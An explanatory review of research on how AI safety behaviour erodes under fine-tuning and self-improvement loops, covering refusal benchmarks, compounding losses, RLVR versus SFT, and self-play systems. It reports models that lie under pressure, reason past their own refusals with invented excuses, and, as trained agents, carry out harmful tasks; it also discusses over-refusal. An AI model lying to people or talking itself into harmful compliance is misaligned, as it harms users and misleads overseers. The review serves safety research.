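# Preserving safety behaviour across repeated rounds of AI self-improvement

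## How a self-improvement loop works and how its safety is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse requests for dangerous help, answer honestly and keep to stated rules. The last three make up most of its safety behaviour. In self-improvement, the model writes its own training problems or answers, software filters them, and the model trains on what is left.

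*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by two properties. The loop runs without people labelling or correcting data, and it repeats, with the products of earlier stages feeding later ones. Separate teacher models and automatic checkers can be part of the loop as long as it is automated. Developers use these loops partly because expert-written data is expensive, and partly because a model learns less from human feedback as it nears human level. Safety is difficult to preserve because the model learned its refusals through training, and every later round changes the same parameters.

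### What training changes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it knows. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Refusals are generated the same way. After a request for bomb-making instructions, a safe model gives "I'm sorry" a high probability and "First, take" a very low one. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which number in the billions for most models discussed here. In each adjustment, called a gradient step, the software measures the error on a small batch of text and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

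In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between the two methods: SFT gives a target at every token but uses text the model would not have written itself, while RLVR uses the model's own text but reduces the feedback to one number per answer.

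Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to answer as though it had that information too. Training is on-policy when the current student generates the training text and off-policy when the text comes from any other source.

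Two further terms recur. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, whose product it adds to each chosen weight matrix. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence between two models is zero when their output probabilities agree. Its value depends on the order in which the models are compared. If one model opens its answer with a refusal 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, the divergence over that single choice is about 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Many protective methods add a KL term to the training error, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

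### The loop as a sequence of models

Call the starting model M₀. It produces a data set D₀, and training on D₀ gives M₁. M₁ then produces D₁, and so on:

Mₜ → Dₜ → Mₜ₊₁

One pass along the arrows is a self-training round. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), a study of a model that writes questions about images, uses nearly the same notation. In its loop, the newest model proposes the questions, but M₀ rewrites and filters them in every round. This matters for safety because one part of the loop never drifts.

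The method of Sick and colleagues illustrates a full round. A generator receives only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then solves the question again without its notes, and once more after paraphrasing the question. The software drops the question if the answer changes. The student model tries each remaining question several times, and the software drops those the student always gets right. The student then trains on the rest by self-distillation from a teacher that can see the notes and whose weights are a running average of the student's. The next round starts from the updated weights with new questions.

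On Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight Google model, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 37.5% to 47.7% with the model's step-by-step thinking switched off. A version trained on three subject areas together gained an average of 7.6 points in those areas but fell from 56.5% to 51.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that no training topic targeted. Refusals could decline in the same way whenever the training data leave them out. The filter would not catch this loss because it tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, and Sick and colleagues acknowledge that errors the model makes consistently still get through.

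An agent (a model that acts through software tools) can carry over stored memories, tools and workflow rules as well as weights. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, count these as part of the state that an agent updates from experience. Updating them can change the agent's later behaviour without any change to its weights. They argue for testing along the whole sequence of updates, because a safe score at one moment does not show how stored material will affect the agent's behaviour when it is reused later.

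### Three meanings of "iteration"

Papers on this subject use "iteration" for quite different amounts of training. In the smallest sense it is one gradient step within a training run. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, write their loop as

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and L for the training error. Each of their steps uses one prompt and one generated answer.

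In other work, the word refers to a sequence of different tasks. For example, a developer fine-tunes a model on medical questions, then on code, then on law. The weights carry over from task to task, but the data come from outside the model, so anything the model has lost does not affect the next data set. Research on continual learning, which produced most of the protective tools, mainly uses this design.

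The largest unit is a full generate-and-retrain round, in which the model writes a new data set, trains on it for many gradient steps, and then writes the next one. At this scale, damage can spread through both the weights and the data.

The boundaries are not always clear. In ordinary SFT the data stay fixed throughout training, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate each answer with the model as updated by the previous step. This is a very tight loop of generation and training, although it reuses a small fixed set of prompts and never writes new problems. Counts of rounds or iterations from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, because a hundred iterations of one prompt each may involve far less training than a single round on thousands of examples.

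### Scoring refusals

The usual safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it fulfils. That share is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N test prompts meant to draw out the harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. HarmBench covers 510 behaviours, of which 400 use only text and the rest include images. The "attack" may be an elaborate prompt built to defeat the model's training, or just the plain request. Studies of erosion often use the plain request because they measure how a model behaves when nobody is trying to trick it.

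The result then depends almost entirely on the judge, which is normally another language model. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) use 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. An answer counts as fulfilment if it delivers the requested material and as a refusal if it contains nothing useful, whether it opens with an apology or with "Sure". They collected more than 7,000 human judgements and found that a small model fine-tuned on such labels agreed with people over 80% of the time.

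Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grade by degree. Their test has 313 prompts, and its judge scores each answer as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, while specificity and persuasiveness run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and gets 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for persuasiveness scores 0.625. An incoherent answer scores 0, the same as a refusal. Against 1,361 answers graded by people, this judge was off by 0.012 on average. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484.

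Judges can differ widely when scoring the same answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used eight judges from published work to score the same set of answers from two Llama models. The ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Moving the cutoff on a single five-point scale lowered the ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length could change ASR by up to 30% under older phrase-matching judges. A trend across rounds is therefore meaningful only if the judge, cutoff and answer length stay the same, and a difference of two or three points between papers may reflect only how ASR was measured.

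A model trained for long enough on its own output can also start producing nonsense, which a judge that checks only for refusals would record as compliance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore exclude any model that gives degenerate answers more than 5% of the time.

The refusal rate cannot be calculated by subtracting the attack success rate (ASR) from 100%, because an answer can neither fulfil a harmful request nor explicitly refuse it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna fulfilled 2.7% of harmful requests on average and explicitly refused 46.0%, so many of its answers did neither.

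### Why refusals alone are not enough

A model that refuses every request has a perfect ASR but is useless. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". Stronger training against harmful requests tends to increase over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), an early over-refusal test suite, found that GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of its safe prompts. Nearly all of these refusals were in a few types of question, including questions about the privacy of fictional characters, of which GPT-4 refused 52%.

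Ranking models by how often they refuse can also put them in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones but ranked seventh by total refusals. The test covers only biology, and Weidener, Brkić and colleagues work at a company that relies on such models to help with research, so their view of which refusals are excessive deserves some caution. Even so, total refusals do not measure how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. A protective method that keeps ASR low across rounds has preserved safety behaviour only if over-refusal has not risen too.

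Honesty needs a separate test because refusal benchmarks measure whether a model withholds dangerous help, and their prompts seldom make it possible to check the model's statements against its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question neutrally, several times, to establish its belief, and then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a client. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Among the models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

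On that test, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A self-training loop that makes a model more knowledgeable could therefore raise its score on a factual quiz without making it more honest. The test also does not count evasions as lies, so a model that declines to answer under pressure is scored as honest. If training makes the model refuse less often, some of its former evasions may become lies that the test counts.

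### How small losses compound

Suppose that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and that each self-training round preserves 98% of the refusals it had before. After t rounds the refusal rate is

R(t) = 0.99 × 0.98ᵗ

After one round, the model refuses 97% of harmful requests. On a test of 440 prompts, that is about nine fewer refusals than before, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After twenty rounds, it refuses only about 66%.

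*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) makes the same argument about alignment techniques in general: a technique that is 99.9% accurate per generation falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. These figures are correct only if every round does the same proportional damage. Losses might instead shrink if the first round removes only the most fragile refusals, or grow if a weakened model writes worse data for its successor. The table compares all three cases, each starting with a 2% loss in round one.

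| Loss of refusals per round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each round (2%, 1%, 0.5%, …) | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Stays at 2% | 97% | 89% | 81% | 66% |
| Grows by one point each round (2%, 3%, 4%, …) | 97% | 81% | 50% | 8% |

A test after the first round cannot distinguish these cases. Only experiments that keep measuring safety over later rounds can show whether the assumption of constant loss holds.

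## One round of harmless fine-tuning: how much refusal is lost, and why

Most of what researchers know about a single round of training comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished chat model on harmless examples that the model did not write. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training weakens refusals when nobody intends it to.

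The experiments used two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and three sets of harmless data. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. Fine-tuning lasted one pass through the data (one epoch). Before and after, each model answered 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

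| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples did far more damage, raising its harmful share to 88.8%. Harmless data weakened refusals more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories. Larger gradient steps and smaller batches generally weakened them further. Extra epochs did not always do so, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried mixing refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250, 500 and 1,000 refusals, the harmful share was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, down from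 31.8% without them but still about four times the starting rate.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Later studies show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but their results differ in size and sometimes in direction. Some of this variation is noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Together with a further experiment described below, these runs produced 150 saved models.

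Every combination fulfilled more of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests after training than before, but the size of the increase varied between runs. Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. A nine-point gap between two protective methods, each tried once, could therefore be due to chance. The high rates also call for some caution, because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the pages for the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had much less refusal behaviour to lose. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, became safer, and they suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

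Most of the same team then ran a larger study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They trained four instruction-tuned models on five data sets with LoRA, using four settings and five epochs for each pair of model and data set. The 1,840 safety questions came from four benchmarks, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. The share of harmful answers usually rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 5.1% before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% at the checkpoints that did best on the four tasks with checkable answers. For Qwen-3-4B, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

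One of the worst results in that study was a measurement error. After training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen-3-4B appeared to give harmful answers 48.7% of the time. It had learned to reply with a single letter and did the same on the safety questions, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on the safety benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly malicious requests.

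We cannot take a single figure for refusals lost per round from these studies and use it in the previous section's compounding formula. Each run also started from a fresh model, not one already fine-tuned on other tasks.

### Forgetting

The simplest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill when trained on something new. Refusal could be lost this way like any other skill if the new training data contain no refusals.

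Fraser and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing the original answers in Alpaca and Dolly with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, then training that model on its own answers. This damaged safety much less than training on the original answers did. On the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one epoch but ended a little less safe than it began. Most of the damage therefore comes from training on text unlike the model's own, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

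This experiment is the closest to a self-training round, and its result is mildly encouraging for self-improvement loops. But it is a gentler test than a real loop, because the questions came from outside and no filter picked out unusually good answers. A self-improvement loop keeps only the answers that pass a check, so that the next model will behave differently from the last.

### The first few words of an answer

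Most other skills survive a little fine-tuning, so forgetting does not explain why refusals disappear so quickly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made that version start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal rarely continues with a harmful answer.

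When the safety-trained model had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. From the first forty tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. The KL divergence between the model before and after safety training was large over the opening tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller further in. Safety training has little effect on later tokens partly because human writers do not compose examples that start to comply and then refuse. Also, a model that always refuses at the first word almost never produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalize.

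If a refusal depends on a few tokens, a small change to their probabilities can remove it. To test this, Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned models in the ordinary way and also with a brake on the opening. The brake multiplies the usual gradient for the t-th token by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ log[π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)])

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the model in training gives that token, π₀(yₜ) is the probability under the original chat model, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was originally. The constant βₜ, which sets how fast the weight shrinks, was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as probable as before, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. The opening of the answer therefore stays close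 to the original while the rest can change.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on three harmless tasks. The ASR before this training was 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Google's Gemma.

| Task | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, with brake | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
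| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

For Llama-2, the brake prevented most of the loss. It lowered accuracy in mathematics by about four points (from 41.7% to 37.4%) and had a smaller effect on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the damage happens in the opening tokens, but weaker evidence about why, because Gemma's safety training is also concentrated there and ordinary fine-tuning barely affected it. Shallow refusals are easy to overwrite, but something else must determine whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular data set overwrites them.

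The depth of a refusal also depends on the training recipe. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model's rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with a staged curriculum and 3.3 with standard training on pairs of better and worse answers.

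### Harmless data that resemble harmful answers

One possible missing factor is the choice of data. On this view, a harmless example does damage when it moves the weights in the same direction as an example of complying with a harmful request. A numbered list of steps for a household repair has the same form as a list of steps for a crime, so learning to write the first may make the second more likely. Fraser and colleagues report that He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched for the harmless examples that cause the most erosion and found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats stood out.

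The Llama-2 results only partly fit this explanation. The tasks clearly differ in how much refusal they erode, as it predicts. But mathematics eroded refusal the least of the three and summaries of everyday conversations the most, which format alone would not predict. The explanation also does not easily account for Gemma, which was trained on the same three tasks and hardly changed.

### Reasoning past a refusal

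Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can fail in another way. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied nine such models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained them on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems, mostly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before this training, the models fulfilled fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, but afterwards they fulfilled between 60% and 95%.

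These rates look much worse than those of 2023, but they were measured by a stricter standard. GPT-5 graded answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as a success, including vague guidance. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues counted only 5s.

In many of the failures, the model's reasoning justifies complying by assuming, with no hint from the user, that the purpose is research, fiction or self-protection, or that the act may be legal somewhere. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, three of the models classified 95% to 99% correctly, so they could still recognise harmful requests.

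Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses influence the model's decision to comply or merely accompany a decision already made. They studied s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and identified one pattern of internal activity that goes with complying and another that goes with judging a request harmful. They stopped the reasoning at each excuse and regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one. The compliance measure rose by 3.1 and perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9 with the original excuse, but both hardly changed with the replacement sentence. Strengthening the "harmful" pattern after an excuse brought refusals back.

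A small amount of safety data prevented most of the loss on StrongREJECT. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model with 50 extra examples of reasoning about safety rules. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 4.9% instead of 80.2%, and its mathematics and science scores did not suffer. The same method cut a Llama model's ASR from 81.7% to 8.1%. Against a collection of elaborate jailbreak prompts, the two retrained models still failed 19.7% and 24.6% of the time. About 37% of the safe answers from the retrained s1.1-7B still contained excuses for complying in their reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach attribute this to a general fall in compliance, which could also increase over-refusal.

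Self-jailbreaking and forgetting are more alike than Yong and Bach's contrast between them suggests, because a model may still be able to identify a request as harmful after losing the habit of refusing it. In every model, at least 40% of the harmful answers involved no self-jailbreaking, so there must be other causes too.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves reasoning and leaves refusals intact. The paper supports this with a theorem and tests.

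The theorem treats an answer as following one of several paths r, roughly a style of approach. Each path has a fixed chance of success g(r) and a fixed chance of being safe s(r). RLVR maximises success minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each path is

p*(r) = p₀(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the starting probability and Z makes the total equal one. With w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), the change in the average safety rate is then at most

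|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

with the covariance and the mean taken over the starting model's paths. When safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose a model uses two paths equally often. One always succeeds and is safe 80% of the time, and the other never succeeds but is always safe, so the model starts out 90% safe. With β = 1, training raises the share of the successful path from 50% to 73%, and safety falls to 85.4%. If both paths had been equally safe, this shift would not have changed the model's safety.

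Cho and colleagues prove a second limit for cases without independence. Safety cannot change by more than √χ², where χ² is the average of (p*/p₀ − 1)² under the starting model. In the example, this limit is 46 percentage points, ten times the actual change. The limit is even looser at the settings they list for their own training, where β is 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At such values, the optimum in the example uses only the successful path and the limit is 100 points, so it does not rule out any change.

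A more basic problem is that the theorem treats each prompt separately, although all prompts share the same weights. If prompts were independent, mathematics training would leave the model's answers to harmful requests unchanged, because those requests earn no reward. But erosion occurs when training on some prompts changes the answers to others. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so the case for RLVR has to rest on the experiments.

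Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with the models they were trained from. The five test sets contain 1,418 prompts: 1,000 from BeaverTails (a broad collection of harmful requests), 178 that solicit hate speech, 40 on controversial topics, 100 on physical safety and 100 general harmful questions. On average, the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT and fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR.

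The average hides a good deal. Weighting their results for each test set by its number of prompts gives these overall rates:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
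| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE algorithm) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the average improvement comes from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning and few refusals to lose. The three runs that began with an instruction-tuned model, the case that matters for preserving safety, all ended slightly less safe. The smallest of these declines could easily be noise. The decline for the 32-billion-parameter model probably is not, since its harmful share on the BeaverTails prompts alone rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. "Maintains safety" is therefore too strong, but the data do support the claim that RLVR did much less damage than SFT to the same starting model, at 4 points compared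 with 15 and 34 for the two SFT models. This comparison is loose, because other teams trained the SFT models on their own data.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies agree about SFT. Both tested s1.1-32B and found that it had lost much of its safety. Seven of the nine models in *Self-Jailbreaking* were trained with SFT, alone or combined with reinforcement learning, or have an undocumented recipe. *Self-Jailbreaking* lists an eighth, Nvidia's Nemotron, as a reinforcement-learning model, but its starting model had already been through SFT, so Nemotron's failures may come from that earlier stage.

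The ninth model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is harder to explain. Yong and Bach report that it was trained only with reinforcement learning, on 47,000 mathematics problems, yet it too fulfilled at least 60% of harmful requests. Their looser standard for harm may account for part of the gap. They also name its starting point only as "Qwen3", which could mean a version with or without instruction tuning. Still, this one model shows that reinforcement learning on harmless problems does not guarantee safety. The training method explains most of the difference between the studies, but probably not all of it.

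Research on forgetting in general suggests why the training method matters. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much performance they lost on other tasks. SFT caused substantial losses, whether the answers came from a larger model or were correct ones the model itself had written before training began. RLVR reached similar or better scores on the new task with hardly any loss. Two of the tests for lost skills concerned safety, but the main results average them with the others.

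Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from RLVR made little difference in most of their comparisons, which weakens a theory of safety based on that penalty. They instead attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data, meaning that the model always trains on its own current outputs. They illustrate this with a toy model whose output distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, which penalises the model for missing any part of the target, so it takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one. RL minimises the divergence in the other direction and can move the new peak to its target without disturbing the old one. When the model has only one peak, SFT forgets slightly less than RL.

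*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. In both SFT and reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. On-policy methods, including one that sampled answers from the current model and trained on the correct ones, learned the task with a smaller divergence.

Training settings may matter as much as the training method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that when developers choose settings for retention as well as new skill, plain SFT forgets far less than earlier work reported and competes well with on-policy self-distillation. Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that smaller steps reduced forgetting but also held back the new skill. The two studies therefore disagree about how much new skill is lost by reducing forgetting, and neither settles the question for refusals.

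For self-training, the main practical concern is how old the data are when the model learns from them. Absolute Zero, a self-play system, uses reinforcement learning on answers from the current model. A loop that generates a data set once and then makes several passes over it is closer to SFT on the starting model's answers, which Chen, Razin and colleagues found was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially and took less computation than generating them at every step.

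## Self-play training and agents that learn from their own experience

Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a training system in which a language model learns to reason by solving problems it writes for itself, with no problems or answers written by people. The researchers released their trained models, so others could measure how this training affected safety.

### How Absolute Zero works

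Every problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Depending on the task, the model must predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program return a given output, or write the program from several input-output pairs and a short description. When it writes a program, it sees only half of the pairs, and the program must also return the correct outputs for the other half.

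Training starts from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes new ones that differ from them.
2. The software runs each new program to find the correct output. It discards programs that crash, use certain forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model tries to solve the remaining problems, and the software checks its answers by running Python.
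4. The model earns rewards for both writing and solving, and a single update changes the weights that both jobs share.

A correct solution earns 1. The reward for writing a problem depends on s, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The reward for a problem is 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it in seven of eight, and zero if it always or never solves it. Training therefore favours problems that are difficult but solvable. The penalty is 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted answer.

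None of these rewards depends on safety. The filter forbids packages that could damage the computer running the code, so it does nothing to preserve refusals. Each step is a small but complete self-training round with a batch of 384 examples.

The method works well for reasoning. After practising only on code, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B the same way, it occasionally produced worrying lines of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

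### Safety before and after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares four Absolute Zero models with the models they started from. It uses 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,300 from SALAD-Bench, and reports a safe rate, the share of answers that a judge model classifies as harmless. It also counts how many of 160 requests for malware from RedCode-Gen the two coding models refused.

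| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

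Every score fell. The smallest HarmBench drop was 18 answers out of 400, which could be partly chance. SALAD-Bench scores fell by 6 to 9 points, and that benchmark is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. The most striking result was on malware, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. All the practice problems were about code, so this fits the idea that harmless training does most damage to refusals of requests that look like the training problems. Refusal rates and safe rates measure different things, so the columns are not directly comparable.

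Shao and colleagues also tested two agents trained on tasks generated for them. AgentGen creates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on records of those tasks. After this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was less safe on a set of 2,000 agent tests.

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and learns from tasks that become harder as it improves. After this training, its rate of unsafe completion on 140 risky computer tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The trained agent carried out kinds of harmful instructions that the original had refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

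Some of SEAgent's increase may come from greater skill. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. But skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o separately judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and that measure also worsened in most risk categories.

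### The course of the decline and its cause

Shao and colleagues reran Absolute Zero on the 7-billion-parameter base and coding models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate trended downwards in both models, and the researchers conclude that the damage to safety is cumulative.

The compounding argument requires measurements like this, but this one is too coarse to show whether the loss per round is constant, shrinking or growing. If the total loss was close to the 4.5 and 7 points seen in the released models, the loss in each ten-step interval was about one answer out of 400. Noise would easily hide a change in a rate that small.

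They then looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, whose self-play problems and solutions contained nothing openly harmful. They used SFT to train a fresh copy of the starting model on every problem solved correctly during self-play. SFT lowered the HarmBench safe rate from 70.5% to 52.25%, a drop of about 18 points, while self-play lowered it by 7 points to 63.5%.

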